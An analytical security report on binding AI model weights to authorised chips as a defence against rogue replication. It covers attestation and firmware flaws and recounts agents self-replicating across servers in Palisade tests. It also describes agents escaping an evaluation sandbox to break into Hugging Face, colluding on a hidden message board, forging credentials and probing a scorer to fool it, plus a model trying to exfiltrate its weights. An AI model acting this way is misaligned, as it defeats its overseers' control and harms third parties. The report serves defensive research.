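A signature check can also fail without a stolen key. On 3 February 2025 AMD announced that researchers at Google had found a way to load their own microcode, the low-level instructions that define how a processor carries out each command, onto its processors. An attacker with administrator access to the server, but no physical access, could use this to defeat the protection of confidential virtual machines.

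The signature check used AES-CMAC to reduce each update to a short value. AES-CMAC is not designed to work as a hash, and it is secure for this purpose only if its key is secret. TechSpot reports that AMD had been using an example key from public NIST documentation since its first Zen processors, released in 2017. The key let the researchers forge updates that the processors accepted.

AMD sent manufacturers fixes for most server processors in December 2024. In April 2025 it added its newest generation, Zen 5, to the list of affected products. Kollenda notes in *The Angry Path to Zen* that unpatched machines still accept custom microcode.

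AMD says that a protected virtual machine can confirm the fix through the attestation report, but this check depends on the report being genuine. On the Milan generation, Shen and Qin's later attack on the root seed lets an attacker forge a report for any firmware version, including the fixed one. A broker that had accepted Milan processors because of AMD's fix would therefore have to reconsider.

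AMD made a mistake in a part of the chip that few outsiders could inspect, and the mistake lasted through several generations. All of this could happen even if every factory and employee was honest.

### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

On 29 October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published research, conducted with NVIDIA, on tampering with a model after it has loaded. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a compromise that affects a model's reasoning and that traditional security tools do not detect. In one example, the researchers altered the model's weights to change the information it gave, according to International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure and turn chatbots* (2026), which cites CNN's coverage. Lyngaas's *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (2026) reports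 that the answers could be dangerous as well as wrong.

Firmware, memory controllers, management processors and other devices help control the memory that holds a running model. According to *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026), the easiest target is the host machine, including its operating system and graphics drivers. Eclypsium calls the result of such an attack an "integrity gap", because the weights producing the answers may no longer be the ones that passed an earlier check.

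The demonstration involved changing a model rather than stealing it. The finding still bears on chip binding, because access that lets an attacker overwrite weights will often let them read the weights too. The public accounts do not establish that the attack defeats a properly configured enclave, which is meant to shut out the host machine. Even so, attestation leaves a gap after start-up, since NVIDIA describes it as typically a one-time event at that point.

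Eclypsium warns in its report that a small change could bias a model towards weakening certificate validation in the code it writes. If a developer used a tampered model to maintain the lock's key broker, the model might weaken the checks that decide which chips receive keys.

Management processors need particular attention because they let administrators install firmware even when a server is off. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security team found 18 vulnerabilities in one set of management processor firmware and built nine working exploits. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers can* covered more than a dozen new flaws in management processors from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others. The researchers' scans found 86,000 such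 processors exposed to the internet.

### Whether AI has weakened the signatures

Trusting any certificate in the chain means assuming that nobody can forge a signature without the private key. AI systems found several weaknesses in cryptography in late 2026, so this assumption needs checking.

Google DeepMind's November result does not appear to threaten attestation. Its AI agents made it easier to forge signatures and break keys in RSA, a long-established signature and encryption method, when the keys are 1,024 bits long. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. NVIDIA's H100 and current Intel and AMD server processors sign their reports with elliptic-curve signatures, which use different mathematics. AMD uses RSA at the top of its certificate chain, but with 4,096-bit keys.

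In September, researchers forged RSA signatures without breaking the key. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes the method as practical only against 1,024-bit keys, but says that in some uses it also reduces the estimated strength of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys. The lower estimates don't mean these larger keys have been broken, but they give manufacturers a reason to check how their root certificates use RSA.

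The December announcement is harder to judge. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not name any algorithm, but it says the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the statement leaves open whether elliptic-curve mathematics is affected. It also reports that an NSA notice called the discoveries "a significant threat", while a joint notice from three agencies found no immediate and widespread threat.

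Public sources do not establish whether attestation signatures are at risk. The advice to adopt post-quantum standards, which replace current public-key methods, suggests that some public-key method is affected, but it may not be elliptic-curve cryptography.

If they were affected, an attacker might be able to calculate a chip's private key from its public key, without going near the chip. Neither a PUF nor a list of individual chips would prevent this, because the list itself consists of public keys. An AI agent could carry out the whole attack by computation.

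Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027. Chips are harder to switch than software, because a chip's permanent start-up code may support only the older signatures. A developer with the chips in its own building can partly remedy this by having each enclave generate a post-quantum key and recording that key in person, while it still has good reason to trust the old signatures.

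### Defences and what they leave uncovered

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA began the Caliptra project in 2022 to design a root of trust that anyone can inspect. A published design makes errors like AMD's reused example key easier for outsiders to find. Caliptra also lets a chip's owner burn extra random data into the chip after delivery, and the chip uses this data to derive a second identity. A factory that had secretly copied the chip's original secret would not know the secret behind the second identity. Newer versions add post-quantum signatures.

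Publishing the design does not prove that the factory followed it. Caliptra is also only a small part of a chip, and the rest of the chip's design can stay secret. A flaw in the enclave that handles the weights could expose them even if the chip's identity were perfect.

Inspectors can compare a finished chip with its design. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), using electron-microscope images of four chips. They found 37 of 40 deliberate changes. The three they missed were on the chip with the smallest features, 28 nanometres, and modern accelerators have even smaller features.

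This kind of inspection destroys the chip, so a developer can only test a sample. If a factory had altered every chip, one successful inspection would reveal it. If it had altered 100 chips out of 10,000, a random sample of 50 would have about a 40% chance of including an altered one. If it had altered only one, the chance would be 0.5%, yet that one chip could be enough to expose the model key if all the chips share it.

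Firmware is easier to inspect because the test leaves the hardware intact. Eclypsium sells a service that compares firmware with a database of more than 30 million known-good files. This can reveal tampering that happened after the firmware left its maker, but not a flaw in the maker's own release, because the flawed file would match the database. Outsiders often can't examine the firmware more closely than this. In *CVE-2024-56161*, a notice about the AMD flaw, Red Hat says it has "very limited to no visibility" into such files and mostly just passes them on.

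A developer could also require several certifiers, such as the chip maker, an independent laboratory and the developer's own staff, to sign for each chip. A thief would then need several signing keys to certify a fake chip. The protection is weaker if all the certifiers rely on the same factory's record of the public key, since they would all certify the wrong key if that record were false. It works best if at least one of them connects to the chip and checks the key directly.

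Revocation limits the damage after a failure only if the systems that enforce it receive updated lists. Matrosov and Pagani found that one official list of banned start-up software lacked entries that Microsoft's version contained. Vendors that used the incomplete list stayed exposed to a publicly known attack for more than six months. A key broker kept offline for safety could also receive revocations late.

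A maker with only a few signing keys can guard each one closely, but a single leak affects a huge number of devices. Using many keys limits the damage from each leak but makes the keys harder to track. Revoking a top-level key could disqualify every accelerator certified under it, and a maker might hesitate to do that while its customers' services depended on those chips.

### The power of chip makers and governments

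Chip binding makes a developer depend on the company that certifies its chips. NVIDIA runs a remote service that checks the evidence from its GPUs. If a developer's broker relied on that service, NVIDIA could stop the developer's models from loading by refusing to approve the chips, and a government could order NVIDIA to do so. An outage might also stop the models from loading.

Supporters of hardware controls see some of this power as useful. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) argues that mechanisms on AI chips could help governments enforce export controls and future rules on dangerous AI development. Few companies make advanced accelerators, so rules for those companies would cover much of the world's AI computing power. If a model escaped, a chipmaker that can refuse certification could also deny keys to stolen chips in places where the developer has no influence.

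In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), NVIDIA argued against building remote shut-off controls into chips, saying they would create a weakness for hackers and hostile states to exploit and would damage trust in American technology. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this argument, but past leaks of signing keys support its security concern. Its concern about trust also had some basis, since Chinese regulators had summoned the company days before publication over alleged backdoors in one of its chips.

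The public also cannot assume that makers and governments will keep each other in check. *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that NVIDIA's chief lawyer called a senior US official about an investigation into Megaspeed, a data-centre company. According to the report, investigators then faced restrictions on their work. If the report is accurate, a regulator might be a weak check on a maker that misused its control over certificates.

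Both sides are mostly arguing about controls that a chipmaker or government would hold. Chip binding restricts where one model can run, not which models a chip may run, and the developer can hold the keys and the list of authorised chips instead. The objection is weaker when the developer has this control, although a government could later require developers to hand over control of the list.

A developer can reduce its dependence further by checking attestation reports on its own servers, using saved copies of the maker's certificates. The maker could then no longer block a model just by closing its service, but the developer might learn of a revoked chip too late. Buying from a second chip maker would also help, but the developer would then have to trust two sets of factories, signing keys and engineers with the same weights.

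## What chip binding would stop in a rogue replication

The sixth premise is that agents can't spread without the weights that chip binding protects. If they could, chip binding would do little against rogue replication, even if every chip, key and manufacturer were sound. An experiment, a study of four AI companies and a serious security incident, all from 2026, provide evidence about this premise.

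### Palisade's replication experiment

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research tested whether AI agents could break into a computer and leave an AI model running on it. The target ran a website with one deliberate security flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to obtain login details, copy a model and its supporting software to the target, and start the model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

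The Qwen models copied their own weights, which Alibaba publishes for anyone to download. The Claude and GPT models copied a Qwen model instead because they had no access to their own weights, which are not public, as Min notes in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*.

| Agent | Model it copied | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
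| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 33% | 15% |

Leaving out refusals is reasonable when measuring what a model can do, and refusals offer little protection with an open-weight model because further training can remove them. The samples are small, though. GPT-5.4's 33% comes from 36 runs, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 50%. But the improvement between generations is too large to be chance. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of its runs, and Opus 4.6 reached 81% nine months later.

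The copies could make further copies. The largest Qwen model succeeded in 9% of attempts starting from a machine that an earlier agent had set up, and in 6% at the next step. In a separate test, Qwen3.6-27B received one instruction on a machine in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help. The researchers then stopped it.

These were easy targets. They had no defences beyond the flawed website, they stored login details where an intruder could find them, and the researchers told the agent where to look. Each target also had GPUs powerful enough to run the model, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers with such GPUs that are both reachable and vulnerable.

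A population of agents grows if each copy makes more than one other before somebody shuts it down. One replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. An agent that succeeds 6% of the time needs about 17 attempts per copy. By a rough calculation, at an hour per attempt, it could make about 14 copies in ten days if it never ran out of targets. The supply of suitable machines therefore probably limits growth more than the success rate does. Chip binding would reduce that supply, because a bound model can run only on machines on its developer's list.

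Outside experts were less alarmed. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, called the experiment a sequence of fairly standard intrusion tasks. He thought criminals using AI agents were a more realistic danger than a model roaming the internet by itself. He also said a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could not currently replicate this way because it would need too much computing power.

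Model size weakens the case for chip binding, because the models a developer would want to lock are already hard to spread. A two-terabyte model would need at least 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights. At the prices Air and colleagues give for H100s, renting them would cost about $60 to $100 an hour, or at least $45,000 a month. Small public models spread easily, but nobody can lock them. Qwen3.6-27B, for example, runs on a single A100 GPU, which costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent.

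Cost is a weaker barrier if agents can earn money or take over a company's GPUs. METR's 2024 account of rogue replication assumed that agents could earn a great deal, but a test in spring 2026 suggested otherwise, at least for legal business. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) says that Claude Opus 4.7 received $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible, and made nothing in any of four runs. Newer models may do better.

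### Rogue agents inside AI companies

METR's study of four AI companies found that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents plausibly had a motive too, but could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation. The motive was usually to finish a very hard task, or appear to, and agents given such tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

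As part of the study, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a malicious model. According to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, the researcher found ways to obtain enough unmonitored computing power to run about one copy of a frontier model. The researcher expected Anthropic to take days, or weeks at most, to catch a model doing this. The models were poor at planning this kind of evasion. When METR showed Anthropic's best models 32 strategies for evading the company's monitoring, half of them effective, the models did little better than chance at picking out the effective ones.

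Model weights were better protected than computing power. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people had to approve access to the weights. An agent at either company would therefore probably have found it easier to misuse the chips it was already running on than to exfiltrate its weights.

The Hugging Face incident in July showed what agents could do from that position. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to be offline. The agents got out through a service that supplied their software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day.

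Investigators from two AI safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They seem to have carried out most of the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

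Three people carried out the investigation over six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and the company could remove non-public information from their account. Comments on LessWrong under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to the narrow scope and to the use of a model that had taken part in the incident. These objections justify caution about inferring the agents' motives, but they matter less for chip binding because OpenAI's own account also describes the agents attacking from inside its research systems. Its summary lists credentials, some internal data and code taken from Hugging Face, but does not mention copies of the agents' own weights.

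Chip binding would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents' models ran on OpenAI's own hardware, in an evaluation OpenAI had started.

### Eight cases

Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, distinguish between an attacker who copies a locked model, one who recovers usable weights, and one who keeps querying the device. A lock can stop the copying but leave the other two possible. The table below extends this idea to eight ways a rogue replication might start or continue. It assumes the developer encrypts the weights properly, runs the model only in enclaves, and releases keys only to individually listed chips.

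| Case | Effect of binding | Premise that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| The model or a person copies out the encrypted file | Prevents the copy from running | 2: the stored model is useless without the chip's identity |
| An intruder reads decrypted weights inside the boundary | Delays | 3: readable weights and keys stay inside |
| A forged attestation report obtains the key | Delays | 4: the broker can tell a genuine chip from a fake |
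| The model stays on authorised chips | Nothing | 6: replication needs these weights on other chips |
| An agent runs an open-weight model instead | Nothing | 6 |
| An agent trains a new model on the outputs | Delays | 6 |
| A human thief has the chips in hand | Delays | 3 |
| The developer published the weights from the start | Nothing | 2 |

### When weights or keys get out

Chip binding works best when only the encrypted weights leave, because the copy cannot run while the key stays secret. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to exfiltrate its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. Such attempts may be rare without a specific trigger. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts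 at self-replication by the end of 2025, although models' measured ability to self-replicate had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

Decrypted weights are harder to protect. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a cluster of machines in the company's research environment. An enclave should keep weights hidden even from an intruder with that control, so it would have been a serious obstacle if the agents had wanted weights from those machines. But an enclave would only delay an intruder who found a flaw in the approved software, since attestation at loading can't show what happens afterwards.

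The model that did most of the damage was also an internal research prototype. Developers save many versions of such a model during training, and chip binding fails if any one of them is left unencrypted. Research models are probably the hardest to keep in enclaves, because they change often and researchers need to inspect them. They may also be more capable than any model on sale.

An attacker can forge an attestation report without access to the model's weights. The TEE.fail attack produced a forged report, and listing individual chips would slow such an attack but not make it impossible.

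The July agents did forge credentials, though more ordinary ones. They exploited a flaw in the package service to make themselves administrators. In a later test, agents using a different model found a signing key and forging code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. They also obtained tokens for the cloud service where OpenAI stores secrets. These incidents show that agents will go after signing keys and administrators' accounts without being told to, though not that they can forge a chip's report. A key broker depends on both those keys and those accounts.

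A human thief who has the chips can take longer and use better equipment. *CloakLM* (2026) warns that probing the hardware can recover readable weights from an accelerator's memory even with confidential computing on. That memory is inside the chip's package, so probing it would require a laboratory. Oesch and colleagues advise defenders to assume that an attacker with enough resources will extract something from a captured device, and to limit the value of whatever can be extracted.

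The thief might not need a laboratory if the stolen servers still work. If the wrapped keys are stored on the same machines, the chips can unwrap them and run the model in the thief's building. If a broker holds the model key, the servers lose their copy when the thief unplugs them and must request it again. By then the developer may have noticed the theft and removed the chips from the list. A broker is therefore the better choice against theft, though it gives an AI agent inside the developer's network another target.

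Chip binding cannot prevent copying if the developer has already published the weights or they have leaked in readable form, because other people already have readable copies on their computers.

### When the model stays on authorised chips

A model that keeps running on its developer's chips can still direct outside machines, as the July agents did. They stored stolen credentials in an account on another company's service and took over a program on the cloud platform Modal to relay their traffic. None of the outside machines needed to run the model.

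Binding also doesn't limit how many copies run on authorised chips, but other mechanisms could. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes TALOS, a system that gives each running copy of a program its own identifier and prevents anyone from cloning it. A key broker could also refuse to release a key once the approved number of copies were running. An agent could still misuse an approved copy, but adding new ones would be harder.

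Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the July incident, considers this kind of internal takeover the main danger. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), a personal view published in August, Cotra predicted that within six months frontier agents could probably set up a covert and persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company. The agents could then weaken the company's monitoring and bring newer models into the group. None of these steps requires weights to leave the company.

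The July incident supports part of this forecast. The agents were active for days before anyone stopped them, even though most were not trying hard to hide from people. An alert drew attention to the message board on 27 June, but the on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. This is compatible with METR's finding that agents could not survive an active investigation, because there was no investigation on the required scale until 19 July. But it suggests that a company may take a long time to start investigating.

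### When agents use another model

Palisade's tests of Claude and GPT come close to showing what a chip-bound model could do. Claude Opus 4.6 ran on Anthropic's servers throughout and could not copy its own weights, so it broke into other machines and installed Qwen on them. In some runs it recognised that Qwen was public and downloaded it from Hugging Face, which the researchers had not suggested, instead of copying the files from the machine it was working on.

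The sixth premise is therefore false as a general claim about rogue replication. Agents can replicate without protected weights, and Palisade's agents installed only models that anyone could download. The narrower claim that spreading a particular frontier model requires that model's weights is still plausible.

The value of the narrower version depends on how far public models lag behind. In Palisade's tests, Claude carried out the first break-in, but the new copy was Qwen, which had to carry out the next one itself. Claude Opus 4.6 needed an average of 1.2 attempts per copy, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needed 5.2. If someone had switched Claude off after the first copy, each further copy would have taken about four times as many attempts. This is a crude estimate, because the two models used different software and the targets were easy. The gap could be much wider on well-defended systems. It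 could also close quickly, since the smaller Qwen3.6-27B already matched GPT-5.4 on this task.

Distillation, or training a new model on a bound model's outputs, falls somewhere between copying the model and replacing it. Binding protects the weights but not the answers, which have to leave the chip for the model to be useful. A billion tokens of answers is about four gigabytes of text, or one five-hundredth the size of a two-terabyte model. Keeping the weights in an enclave doesn't prevent distillation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes DistilLock, a system designed to let a student model learn from a teacher inside an enclave on the user's own device without exposing the teacher's weights.

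Distillation still takes a rogue agent time and money. The agent needs chips for the training, a public model to start from and enough skill to run the process, and the student will usually be weaker than its teacher. The student may also fail to pick up any tendency to escape that the original model had, though it could still spread if it were released with instructions to do so. Binding therefore slows the agent down by forcing it to train an imitation instead of copying a file.

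### The case for binding

The best argument for binding is that it keeps the most capable models on a list of known machines, where their developer can still switch them off. An unbound copy of a frontier model could run on any group of GPUs that is large enough.

In July, OpenAI took nine days to shut down the responsible family of models, even though it owned them, controlled the systems and had strong reasons to act quickly. It started containing the agents on 20 July, and by 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving those models and locked down the weights. On 29 July it shut down another version, which it had overlooked because it handled little traffic. OpenAI would have had no comparable way to find and stop a copy on unknown servers abroad. A key broker would also have helped inside the company, since withdrawing the keys would have prevented any version from loading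 again, including the overlooked one. Copies already running would have continued until somebody stopped them or their permission expired.

Limiting a model to a few locations also helps outsiders monitor how it is used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that such monitoring works only if it covers every running copy. It suggests confining the weights to a few data centres, and says this may be the only chance to monitor use.

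Security specialists seem to favour this approach. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the most important work in AI security, with help from more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. It places confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells AI security services. The ranking suggests that few of these people consider the problem solved, but it is not evidence that the methods work.

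The main objection is that these benefits all end once somebody extracts the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that security strong enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to build. An AI system acting alone is less capable of physical attacks than a state, but it may not be weaker in software for long. The July agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws. Binding may therefore protect a model only for months or years, but that could be long enough, because a frontier model becomes less exceptional as others catch up.

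### The case against binding

Critics can point out that binding only guards against an agent taking its own weights. The agent could still stay where it is, install a public model elsewhere or train an imitation. The routes agents used in 2026 were ones that binding doesn't affect. The Hugging Face attackers stayed on OpenAI's systems, and Palisade's agents spread with public weights. Enclaves, brokers and lists of chips also take skilled people and money that a developer could use to monitor its agents instead. A developer might monitor them less carefully because it believed they couldn't escape.

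The routes that chip binding leaves open are less dangerous. If an agent stays inside the developer's systems, a developer that notices can still turn it off. If it installs a public model, the resulting copies are no more capable than what criminals can already download. A distilled model takes time to train and will probably be weaker than the original. Only the escape of the original weights would put a frontier model permanently out of the developer's reach, and binding makes that harder. Limits on outbound data would complement binding by slowing the removal of weights, whether or not they are encrypted.

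This answer is convincing about exfiltration but weaker about agents that stay inside the company. "The developer can still turn it off" assumes that the developer notices in time and that the agents haven't taken over the systems needed to shut them down. If Cotra's forecast is right, that assumption may soon be unsafe. Agents with lasting control of a developer's systems could also attack the chip binding itself, by editing the broker's list or adding an export function to the software that the enclave runs. A developer that can't do both should therefore prioritize monitoring and restricting its internal agents over chip binding, because binding depends on those controls.

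Binding is most valuable for a developer's newest and strongest models, which have no public equivalent, and becomes less valuable as open-weight models catch up. A developer with limited enclave capacity would do best to use it for those models, including unreleased ones, and to stop using it for a model once a similar one is free to download.
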